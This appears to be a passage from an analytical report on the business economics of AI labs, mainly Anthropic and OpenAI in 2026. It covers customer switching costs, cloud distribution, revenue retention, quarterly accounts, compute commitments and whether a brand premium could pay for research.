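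Suppose the application would cost $500,000 without this help. If experience has made kα equal to 1, staying costs $250,000. If η is 0.25, switching to the rival's model costs $400,000, or 60% more for the same result. A company that spent only $250,000 on the rival's model would get an application about a fifth worse, even though the two models would score the same on a public test.

This advantage depends on how much of the experience is specific to one supplier. If half of it carried over to a new supplier, switching would cost about $267,000 and the company would have little reason to stay. Routing tools and well-designed tests probably make more of it transferable. The engineers' knowledge belongs to the customer, so a lab benefits from it only while it is hard to use with other suppliers.

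A supplier can influence whether customers stay through its prices and how much it publishes. Xu and colleagues find that when a customer's experience with the model matters little, the supplier does best to charge a high price, publish everything and let the customer go. When experience matters more, the supplier keeps the high price but publishes less, to make leaving harder. When it matters most, the supplier charges a low price early on, so that the customer uses the model heavily and learns a lot about it. The labs' generous coding subscriptions fit that last strategy, though ordinary competition for customers would also explain them.

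But in this model the supplier that keeps its customer has to match the rival's low price in the second period, because Xu and colleagues consider only cases where the effect of experience is too weak to support a higher one. A stronger effect could support a premium, but nobody seems to have measured how strong it is. Xu and colleagues suggest giving teams of developers different amounts of practice with one supplier's model, then comparing what it costs each team to reach the same quality on a new task. They also assume that the suppliers' models are equally capable, and a rival with a much better model could outweigh a year of experience.

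### Moats above the model

Narayanan and Kapur expect the labs to earn their lasting profits from finished products. They describe four kinds of moat that such products could create and a pricing strategy that would let the labs earn more from the products.

| Source of advantage | How it would work | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Memory, documents, custom skills and workflows build up around one supplier's product | Much of the most useful data is in systems such as Salesforce and SAP, which the labs don't control |
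| Ecosystem | More customers attract more outside developers, whose add-ons attract more customers | OpenAI's store for custom chatbots failed to take off, and Claude's plugins are too limited to keep anyone |
| Commercial | Long contracts, spending commitments and prepaid credits make leaving expensive | Experienced buyers will insist on being able to leave, and competition regulators can easily spot such terms |
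| Behavioural | Staff develop skills that suit one product and lose practice at working without it | The clearest case, the protest over GPT-4o, came from individual users |
| Charging for results | Once customers are tied in, the lab takes a share of the savings or a fee for each problem solved | The labs can't yet measure results well, and both sides can manipulate them |

Customer support illustrates the last doubt. If a lab charged for each request its agent resolved, customers could put several problems into one request, and the agent could close requests without solving the problems.

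The most ambitious version of embedding is an agent that works alongside every team in a company. Narayanan and Kapur's example is Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. Over time it could learn things that nobody has written down and become a "digital employee that effectively cannot be fired". They expect companies to resist this idea more than any other for that reason. Companies have so far been reluctant even to let labs train on their data, although Narayanan and Kapur say one willing customer in each industry might be enough to start.

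Google and Microsoft could use most of these strategies more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic. They already hold many companies' documents and email, and they can add an AI assistant to a contract the customer was going to renew anyway. The assistant then seems free, which makes it hard for a separate supplier to compete on price. Embedding may well make customers stay, but they may stay with Google or Microsoft rather than with OpenAI or Anthropic.

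### Selling through another company's cloud

Many businesses buy models from a cloud company instead of from the lab. Anthropic sells Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI now sells some products through Amazon's. A company that runs its systems on Amazon's cloud has already approved Amazon as a supplier and signed a contract, so it can start using Claude without repeating most of that work. Its spending on Claude may also count towards what it has promised to spend with Amazon.

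Selling through a cloud company removes much of the cost of winning a customer, but it makes the lab depend on that company for distribution. The cloud company bills the customer, lists competing models beside the lab's and keeps part of the money. Amazon's model service, Bedrock, lets developers call many companies' models with the same kind of request. Customers can therefore change models easily but would find it harder to leave Amazon, so the cloud company gets most of the benefit of switching costs.

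Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan and Kapur, expects lock-in to come mainly from alliances between cloud companies and labs, such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. These alliances have since become less exclusive. OpenAI is now on Amazon's cloud, and Anthropic is on Microsoft's. A lab that sells through every cloud reaches more customers and depends less on any one cloud company, but it loses whatever protection an exclusive partner might have given it.

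Cloud sales also make it harder to compare the labs' revenue. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic reports revenue gross where other companies report it net, which makes its figures look larger. This difference probably applies to sales through cloud companies. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, gross accounting records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, while net accounting records $80 of revenue. One lab's revenue lead over another could therefore partly reflect accounting.

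### What a retention rate of 900% means

Anthropic's most striking evidence of loyalty is its net revenue retention, which compares what a group of existing customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. For most business software companies, 120% would be a very good result. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's figure was about 900% at the end of September, according to both versions of the company's share prospectus. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article on the German investment site finanzen.net, likewise says that existing customers were paying nine times as much as a year before. In June, PitchBook had estimated 140%, with an upper limit of 170%.

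The measure combines two things:

net revenue retention = share of last year's revenue that came from customers who stayed × growth in those customers' spending

Very different customer bases can therefore produce the same 900%:

| Share of last year's revenue from customers who stayed | Growth in their spending | Net revenue retention |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 times | 900% |
| 75% | 12 times | 900% |
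| 40% | 22.5 times | 900% |

The middle row is quite possible. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that the average business spent 13 times as much on tokens in January 2026 as in January 2025. If Anthropic's customers increased their token spending that much and their spending with Anthropic ninefold, Anthropic's share of their token budgets fell by almost a third. But Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) reports that company spending on deploying AI grew just over fourfold in a year, to $177 billion, and by that standard Anthropic's share rose substantially. Neither is an exact benchmark for the 900% figure, because Ramp's growth figure covers an earlier period and Menlo, which invests in Anthropic, counts a broader category of spending.

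Anthropic's total revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, about 12 times the $1.38 billion of a year earlier. If the retention rate applied exactly to those quarters, existing customers would have provided about $12.4 billion of that revenue and new ones about $4.5 billion. Most of the growth came from existing customers, which is good evidence that they found Claude useful but weaker evidence that they would stay if a rival's model were better or cheaper.

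Net revenue retention will also fall as growth slows, even if customers are just as loyal. Revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters. At that rate, it would be 4.6 times as high after a year, and if existing customers provided the same share of it, net revenue retention would drop from 900% to about 340%. An investor who treated retention as a measure of loyalty would wrongly conclude that customers had become much less loyal.

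A better measure of loyalty is gross revenue retention, which ignores extra spending and so can never exceed 100%. In the table it would be at most 100%, 75% and 40%. Even that would mainly describe the biggest customers. According to Rijo, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months, and about 250 of them brought at least $10 million. One customer spending $10 million counts for as much as a hundred spending $100,000, so many smaller companies could leave without much effect on either retention figure.

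### Have customers left for cheaper models?

In 2025, developers seemed reluctant to leave closed models. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, which found that closed models handled about 80% of tokens between May and September. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, while open models cost $0.23 and reached about 90% of their performance. The study estimated that moving more work to open models could save the world economy about $25 billion a year. Taboga concludes that users were paying for reliability and integration, and to avoid a difficult switch.

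The avoidance of a difficult move is the least convincing of these, because OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing a line of code. They may simply have needed the last 10% of performance, or they may not have tried the alternatives yet. Either way, the closed models' share soon fell. Taboga's estimates cover closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All tokens on OpenRouter | Closed models from the four labs | Their share |
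|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The four labs' closed models handled nearly three times as many tokens in July as in January, so developers as a group didn't abandon them. But these models got only 17% of the 50.5 trillion tokens a week that OpenRouter added over that period. The rest went to other models, and old customers may have moved some of their existing work to those models too. As Nicolas's figures implied, closed models' share of spending fell much less than their share of tokens.

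Ordinary businesses have moved much more slowly. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* tracks payments to platforms that give companies access to many models, including open and Chinese ones. In June 2026, 5.8% of the businesses that paid for AI used such a platform, up from 4.5% in January. Of those, 93.2% also paid Anthropic and 85.8% paid OpenAI, so they were adding cheap models to what they already bought. Their median spending was $248 per employee a month, compared with $10.59 for all businesses that paid for AI. Open models probably look much stronger on OpenRouter because its customers are mostly developers and come from all over the world.

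The start-up Lindy, which sells AI assistants, moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and expected to save several million dollars, according to press reports that Taboga cites. Companies like Lindy have an unusually strong reason to switch, because the model accounts for a large part of their product's cost. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap.

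A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees also used Airbnb as an example, along with DoorDash and the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the report warned that removing Chinese models from American companies would take years. The chairs want to restrict these models, so they had reason to make the problem sound serious. But if they are right, switching costs also protect open-weight models, and the labs may struggle to win this work back.

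Many companies have cut their bills without changing suppliers. Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months, and its president, Andrew Macdonald, questioned whether the spending on Claude was benefiting customers much. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that Uber then capped monthly token spending at $1,500, apparently per employee, and that Microsoft cancelled its staff's Claude Code licences. Microsoft sells a competing coding tool, so its decision is weak evidence of Claude's quality. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that other companies have made a cheaper model the default for all staff. Most of the growth in use came from cheaper models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. The labs kept those customers but earned less from each token.

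### What investors made of a new rival

Taboga mainly studies how financial markets reacted to DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. If switching costs and trust protect the leading labs, a strong new rival should hurt companies that lack those advantages more than it hurts OpenAI or Anthropic.

American share indexes fell by almost the same amount after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, but different companies lost the most. After R1, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its value, apparently because investors thought AI would need fewer chips. After K3, Nvidia fell 4.6%, while two Chinese labs, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Both sold models close to the frontier and had little other business. Alibaba and Tencent, which also train models but have cloud services and huge customer bases, lost about 1%. Futures contracts linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which traders could buy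 on cryptocurrency exchanges before the companies listed, fell 1.8% and 5.0%.

These results fit Taboga's view that customers buy a whole service, including software, support and a contract, and that releasing a model's weights doesn't reproduce the rest of it. They also fit a simpler explanation, that Zhipu had the best open-weight model until Kimi K3 appeared, and customers who choose open-weight models can switch more easily than most. The 6.5% fall in Alphabet, Google's parent company, is harder to explain, because Alphabet has more customers and better distribution than almost anyone, yet it fell more than the contracts linked to either lab.

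Taboga warns against treating the price changes as effects of the two releases. The July period covered only three days and coincided with company results, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the US and Iran. Few people traded the futures contracts, so their prices may not mean much. The study therefore shows at most that investors didn't expect a single new rival to take the leading labs' customers quickly.

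### Did buyers follow quality, price or name?

Ramp's records of what American businesses pay for are the best evidence of how buyers chose between OpenAI and Anthropic. VentureBeat reports the figures for April 2025, and Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* covers the month Anthropic took the lead.

| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | under 8% | about 32% |
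| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| June 2026 | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Ramp counts a business as a lab's customer if it paid the lab anything that month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*), so a $20 subscription counts as much as a $20 million contract. The sample covers more than 85,000 businesses that use Ramp, which aren't typical of all American companies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures both jumped by seven or eight points between April and June 2026, perhaps partly because the data was revised. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is safer to compare over time than either lab's figure, and it doubled from about two points in April to four in October.

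OpenAI's famous name didn't protect its lead. ChatGPT was most people's introduction to AI, and VentureBeat says this helped OpenAI win its early business customers. A year later Anthropic had passed it, and by February 2026 Anthropic was winning about 70% of the contests between the two. Anthropic had started with engineers, who recommended Claude inside their companies, so its reputation there came from people who had used the product.

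OpenAI didn't lose many customers, though. Its share was about the same in April 2026 as a year earlier, and by October it had grown. In that month 56.8% of businesses paid for some AI product, so at least 28.6% paid both OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp says that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier, but many of them probably kept paying the old one. Anthropic mostly grew by becoming a second supplier, which requires less loyalty to Anthropic and less willingness to leave OpenAI than replacing OpenAI would.

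Price doesn't explain Anthropic's rise either. In May, Kharazian wrote that OpenAI's Codex did the same tasks more cheaply and that moving to it cost very little. Claude also had outages and strict usage limits at the time, yet Anthropic gained customers. Buyers seem to have chosen Claude for how well it worked, particularly at coding, and tolerated its price and unreliability. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

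Customer-support teams may choose differently. Their share of spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian thinks this work suits fast, cheap models better than the labs' most profitable ones. A newcomer can also gain customers quickly. The share of businesses paying SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, rose from 4% in July to 6.3% in October, although its models were well behind the leaders'.

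Anthropic's slower third quarter is the best test of whether customers react when quality slips, but the slowdown has several competing explanations. Besides the weaker models, Mowshowitz points to Anthropic's data retention terms for its Fable model, which would deter companies with strict data storage rules however good the model was. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that businesses had adopted Fable more slowly than expected.

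The season and falling prices may also have contributed. Engineers take holidays in August, and the heaviest-spending 1% of Ramp's customers spent 9.7% less per employee that month. Both labs had cut prices, and by early September businesses were paying 41% less per token than at the peak in March. Anthropic's share of businesses hardly changed over the summer, so few customers can have left. Its customers were spending less than it might have hoped, which any of these explanations could account for.

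By October the heaviest users were spending more than before the summer, so the holidays probably mattered. But Anthropic's revenue from tokens rose only 0.5% that month, while OpenAI's rose 2.1%. Prices across the market fell 21%. If Anthropic's prices fell as much, its customers used about 27% more tokens and paid almost the same. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Anthropic has had the top-scoring model since late October, and Ramp's customers usually spend less on AI around November and December. A clear rise in spending on Claude during those months would therefore be strong evidence that buyers choose suppliers by model quality.

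## Are the labs profitable, and could a brand premium pay for their computing?

Anthropic came close to breaking even in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI, the better-known company, spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it published them in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its initial public offering. It added the third-quarter figures a week later in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from journalists who have seen its documents or spoken to its investors.

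### Anthropic's accounts

Computing is by far Anthropic's largest cost. The table uses the company's unaudited figures as Rijo and Sacra report them. The first-quarter figures and the second quarter's computing cost are calculated from the totals and ratios they report.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
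| Compute and infrastructure | about $3.4 billion | about $5.6 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.67 billion | +$0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |

Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The company attributes the improvement since then to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had reserved in advance. Reserved machines cost the same whether busy or idle, so new customers add revenue without raising computing costs until the machines are full.

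That seems to have happened in the third quarter. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that Anthropic usually reserves capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand was higher than it expected. The company rented $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter and computing costs rose by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

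Some of this should be temporary. If the short-notice machines cost twice the long-contract price, which would fit what SpaceX has been charging, Anthropic paid $2.5 billion more than it would have under long contracts. Without that extra cost, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion. The price cuts may last longer. Nolan reports that they reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, slightly more than the operating loss.

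Anthropic prefers to quote an adjusted operating margin, which fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. This measure excludes shares given to staff and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. The adjusted profit in the third quarter was $2.5 billion, so the staff shares must have cost about $1.1 billion. Excluding the donations is reasonable if they don't recur on that scale, but excluding the shares is harder to defend because Anthropic would otherwise have to pay its engineers more in cash. Adding back only the donations gives a margin of about 8%.

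Whether 8% or 15% is enough depends on how much capital it takes to earn it. Anthropic had raised about $141 billion. At a 10% cost of capital, it would need to earn $14 billion a year on that, but its adjusted profit implies only $10 billion. Mowshowitz points out, however, that Anthropic still had about $131 billion of the money. The return on the roughly $10 billion it had used looks very high. Neither calculation includes the data centres that Anthropic has promised to rent, which matter far more than the money it has raised.

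### Why the net loss was $104 billion

Anthropic reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the nine months to September, although its operating loss was less than $1.3 billion. Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares.

Suppose investors lend a company $10 billion in return for the right to 100 million shares, then worth $100 each. If the price rises to $300, the company owes the investors shares worth $30 billion, so it records a $20 billion loss even though it hasn't paid any cash. Once the investors take their shares, the debt disappears.

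Revaluations of this kind accounted for $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion loss in the first half, according to Blake (2026), in *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue*, and for most of the $23.3 billion loss in the third quarter. They were so large because Anthropic's value had risen so fast. Earlier shareholders did lose something, since they own a smaller part of the company than if the noteholders had paid the later price. But the revaluations don't show whether selling AI is profitable. The cash figures are more useful here, and Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the nine months.

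### OpenAI's losses, and why the two revenues don't match

OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50% in the third quarter, from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, while its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. The margin improved from −150% to −109% because revenue grew faster than the loss, but costs rose by about $4.1 billion, more than the $3.3 billion of extra revenue.

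The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to better models, AI agents and aggressive price cuts. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off listing its shares until 2027. Blake's *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports internal projections that OpenAI will burn about $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030. That is an average of about $56 billion a year, compared with $8.5 billion in 2025.

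OpenAI probably loses more partly because about 95% of ChatGPT's users don't pay but still cost money to serve. The reported figures don't separate that cost from research. But a margin as bad as OpenAI's can recover quickly. In 2025 Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of about $4.6 billion, according to 龙's Wallstreetcn article *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which draws on Reuters reporting.

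Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are hard to compare because Anthropic reports the full value of sales through cloud companies (gross), while OpenAI reports only its own share of certain partner sales (net). Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that accounting rules allow both methods because the treatment depends on a company's role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who has to deliver the product.

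The choice affects revenue and margins, but not profit. If a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $16 and the lab's other costs are $75, the lab makes $9 either way. That is a margin of 9% if the lab reports $100 of revenue, or 11% if it reports $84.

In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, up from 11% in 2023, and the two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar. If those proportions held in the third quarter, Anthropic paid about $1.3 billion for this distribution, more than twice its operating loss. Amazon and Google are its investors, suppliers and competitors, and Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that they can see its prices and commercial terms.

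The same proportions give a rough comparison of the two labs. Net accounting would reduce Anthropic's third-quarter revenue from $17.0 billion to about $15.7 billion. The adjustment is much larger for OpenAI, whose annualised revenue in September was $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's. At that ratio, OpenAI's third-quarter revenue would be $14 billion by Anthropic's method.

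| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue with cloud sales counted in full | $17.0 billion | about $14 billion |
| Revenue with only the lab's share counted | about $15.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | +$2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |

Anthropic leads by $3 billion under one method and nearly $6 billion under the other, though these conversions are approximate. According to 董's Wallstreetcn article *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, which draws on Bloomberg, investors who tried to put the two companies on the same basis concluded that they didn't have enough information. Accounting can't explain OpenAI's losses in any case, since $10.9 billion is 78% of $14 billion.

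Run-rate revenue can mislead even more when a company is growing fast. OpenAI expects actual revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, half the run-rate it forecasts for the end of the year. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, compares the attention run-rate revenue gets to studying a kindergartner's report card. He thinks investors should ask how much the labs must sell to cover their spending and justify valuations above $1 trillion.

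### What Anthropic has promised to spend

A further amendment on 10 November raised Anthropic's spending commitments from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of this is due in the 12 months to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

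Some of these promises are much firmer than others. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even for machines it never uses, though it pays only as they deliver the capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. But its contracts with SpaceX can be ended on 90 days' notice, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) report in *Anthropic, First Read*. Deutscher puts the SpaceX deal at more than $100 billion, so at least a ninth of the total may be fairly easy to escape.

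Anthropic's name has apparently not been enough to secure every deal. Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips, is backstopping a $63 billion chip deal for Anthropic, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). In a backstop, a stronger company usually promises to cover payments if the buyer can't. Lenders who fully trusted the buyer would have little need for that promise.

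*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts the company's fixed computing bills with customers who can leave at any time. In 2025 two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue, and most of its large customers had no long-term contract. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that customers go to competitors if the company reserves too little computing, and that revenue may not cover the bill if it reserves too much. He said in December 2025 that the company plans around a pessimistic forecast that it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

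Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion before fees. Together these would cover a little over two years of its average commitments up to 2030, if it had no other bills.

### How much revenue the commitments require

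The commitments up to the end of 2030 cover four and a quarter years. If Anthropic keeps spending 58% of its revenue on computing, as it did in the third quarter, then:

- average commitments: $451.6 billion ÷ 4.25 years = $106 billion a year
- revenue needed: $106 billion ÷ 0.58 = $183 billion a year

(The slightly lower commitments in the 2 November amendment give about $180 billion.) At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion a year, so it needs about 2.7 times its current revenue.

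Anthropic could earn enough revenue even if it grew more slowly than it has so far. With $70.7 billion due by September 2027, it would need revenue of $122 billion over those 12 months. It would reach that by growing about 25% a quarter, roughly half its third-quarter rate. Its annualized revenue would then be $166 billion, and its revenue would have to average about $200 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. But if growth fell to 10% a quarter, Anthropic would take in about $87 billion in the first year, and the $70.7 billion would use up 82% of it.

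The result also depends on how much of its revenue the company can afford to spend on computing and how many commitments it can drop.

| Share of revenue spent on computing | Revenue needed if Anthropic keeps every commitment | Revenue needed if it cancels a quarter of them |
|---|---|---|
| 48%, as in the second quarter | $221 billion a year | $166 billion a year |
| 58%, as in the third quarter | $183 billion a year | $137 billion a year |
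| 70% | $152 billion a year | $114 billion a year |

This estimate of the target could be too high, because Anthropic plans to build data centres as well as rent them. Accountants spread the cost of a building or a machine over its working life, so the yearly expense may be lower than the payments. But the estimate could also be too low, because Anthropic will probably sign more contracts before 2030, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more computing than it has reserved.

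### Could a brand premium cover the research?

If a rival offered a model as good as Anthropic's without having to recover the cost of developing it, Anthropic could charge more than that rival only for its brand. The rival could be a cloud company running an open-weight model, or Google using its search profits.

Anthropic doesn't publish how it divides its computing between research and customers. Dylan Patel's estimate for AI labs was 60% for research and development and 40% for serving customers. If that applies to Anthropic, each $100 of third-quarter revenue, on the adjusted basis, went on:

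- serving customers: $23
- research computing: $35
- salaries, sales and other running costs: $27
- profit: $15

A rival with the same costs apart from research computing could charge $50 for the same work and break even. If buyers will pay a premium of b for the name, Anthropic can charge $50 × (1 + b), and the share of its revenue that it can spend on research or keep as profit is

b ÷ (1 + b)

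Research computing takes 35% of revenue at the third-quarter rate, which leaves these margins:

| Premium over the equivalent rival | Share of revenue that comes from the premium | Margin left after research computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | −26% |
| 30%, about what the largest audit firms charged in Australia | 23% | −12% |
| 54% | 35% | 0% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |
| 216%, the premium on Bayer aspirin at CVS | 68% | 33% |

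Anthropic would need to charge twice as much as an equally good rival to keep its present margin, and about 50% more than that rival to break even. There is little sign that buyers would pay either premium, since Anthropic and OpenAI have charged about the same for their best models and for standard consumer plans. Anthropic's largest customers employ engineers to compare models, so they are more like the pharmacists who buy store-brand aspirin than the shoppers who pay extra for Bayer.

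The premium could be smaller if every serious rival also had to pay for research. They would all have costs near $85 and could charge enough to cover them, as long as none started a price war. A brand would then help to cover any shortfall but would not have to support the whole research budget. The danger comes from suppliers that don't need their AI sales to pay for research, including Google, Meta and the companies that run open-weight models.

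Revenue growth could also help. Anthropic's research computing came to roughly $24 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. If it stayed there while revenue rose to $183 billion, it would take only 13% of revenue, and a 15% premium, half of what the auditors charged, would cover it. But if 60% of the $106 billion a year that Anthropic has committed goes to research, the research bill rises to $64 billion and stays at 35% of revenue. A modest brand premium could therefore pay for research only if the labs' research spending stopped growing in proportion to their sales.

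### Does the industry need $16 trillion a year?

Narayanan and Kapur ask a similar question about the whole industry. They start from estimates that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s, and suppose that the industry has to recoup it over five years at a net margin of 5%. For the lower figure:

$4 trillion ÷ 5 years ÷ 0.05 = $16 trillion of revenue a year

The higher figure gives $32 trillion, about a quarter of the world's yearly output. They use the estimate to show that huge sales volumes can't make up for thin margins.

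But this counts the infrastructure twice. Net margin is the share of revenue left after all costs, including depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the price of a machine over its working life. A company with a 5% net margin therefore earns that 5% after recovering that year's share of its investment.

To avoid counting the infrastructure twice, suppose that all costs other than its depreciation, such as electricity and salaries, take 55% of revenue. With revenue of $2 trillion a year, those costs are $1.1 trillion and depreciation on $4 trillion of infrastructure is $0.8 trillion. That leaves $0.1 trillion, a net margin of 5%. The required revenue is therefore $2 trillion a year, an eighth of their figure.

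Investors would get their money back at that level, but they would earn only about 4% a year. If they require 10%, the industry has to pay them $1.06 trillion a year for five years on a $4 trillion investment, out of the 45% of revenue left after other costs.

| Assumption | Yearly revenue needed to recoup $4 trillion | Yearly revenue needed to recoup $8 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapur's calculation | $16 trillion | $32 trillion |
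| Infrastructure counted once, 5% net margin | $2 trillion | $4 trillion |
| Infrastructure counted once, 10% yearly return | $2.3 trillion | $4.7 trillion |
| 10% yearly return, but other costs take 80% of revenue | $5.3 trillion | $10.6 trillion |

Narayanan and Kapur's figure would be right if companies had only 5% left before paying for the infrastructure, which a severe price war could cause. But they compare their 5% with airlines' net margins, which are what remains after paying for the planes.

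Even the corrected figures would be hard to meet. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter, or about $108 billion a year, roughly a twentieth of $2 trillion. The two labs don't have to produce the full $2 trillion, because the same data centres also support Google's search, Meta's advertising and ordinary cloud services. SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) forecast nearly $4 trillion of capital spending by 2030 and just under $2 trillion of AI revenue over the same period, with break-even early in the next decade. Payback would then take longer than Narayanan and Kapur's five years, and many of today's chips will be obsolete by then.

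Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer technology firms' expectations from their spending. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were due to spend roughly double that in 2026. In the paper's model, this spending makes sense if the firms see a good chance of a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. Without a matching rise in profits, the firms risk bankruptcy.

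### What if a lab stopped training?

A lab with a famous name could stop developing frontier models and sell the ones it has. Without the expense of research computing, Anthropic's adjusted profit in a quarter like the third would rise from $2.5 billion to about $8.5 billion. It is unclear how long customers would keep paying the same price.

Open-weight models have been catching up with the best closed ones in roughly two to ten months. After that, a lab's price would depend on what rivals charge for an equivalent model and how much more buyers will pay for the lab's brand. The table uses the same costs as before and an assumed brand premium of 30%. All figures are for usage that originally brought in $100 of revenue.

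| Situation | Revenue | Serving customers | Other running costs | Research computing | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps training and stays ahead | $100 | $23 | $27 | $35 | $15 |
| Keeps training, but cheap rivals match it | $65 | $23 | $27 | $35 | −$20 |
| Stops, and rivals haven't caught up yet | $100 | $23 | $27 | $0 | $50 |
| Stops, rivals catch up, every customer stays | $65 | $23 | $27 | $0 | $15 |
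| Stops, rivals catch up, half the customers leave | $32.50 | $11.50 | $27 | $0 | −$6 |

A 30% premium is enough for a lab that stops doing expensive research. If every customer stays, the lab makes as much profit as it did at the frontier, on a third less revenue. It can lose up to about 36% of its business before it makes a loss, or more if it cuts staff.

But customers would have good reasons to leave. Established software companies can keep making money from old products for decades because the products still do the same job, and Narayanan and Kapur give this as one reason the companies' gross margins have stayed at 75% or more. An old AI model still does the same job too, but its rivals soon do it better or more cheaply. Anthropic would be especially exposed, since its business customers seem to have chosen Claude for its quality and most of them already pay OpenAI too. OpenAI's consumer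 business would probably last longer, because most people who use ChatGPT use no other chatbot. But they pay little or nothing, so OpenAI would depend more on advertising.

Anthropic's contracts would make it hard to stop training in any case. On Patel's split, serving its customers took about $16 billion worth of computing a year at the third-quarter rate, and it has to pay $70.7 billion by September 2027. It would need to cancel contracts for nearly $55 billion worth of machines or rent them out. While computing is scarce, it might rent them out at a profit, as SpaceX does. But a frontier lab that suddenly stopped training would free so much capacity that it could help end the shortage.

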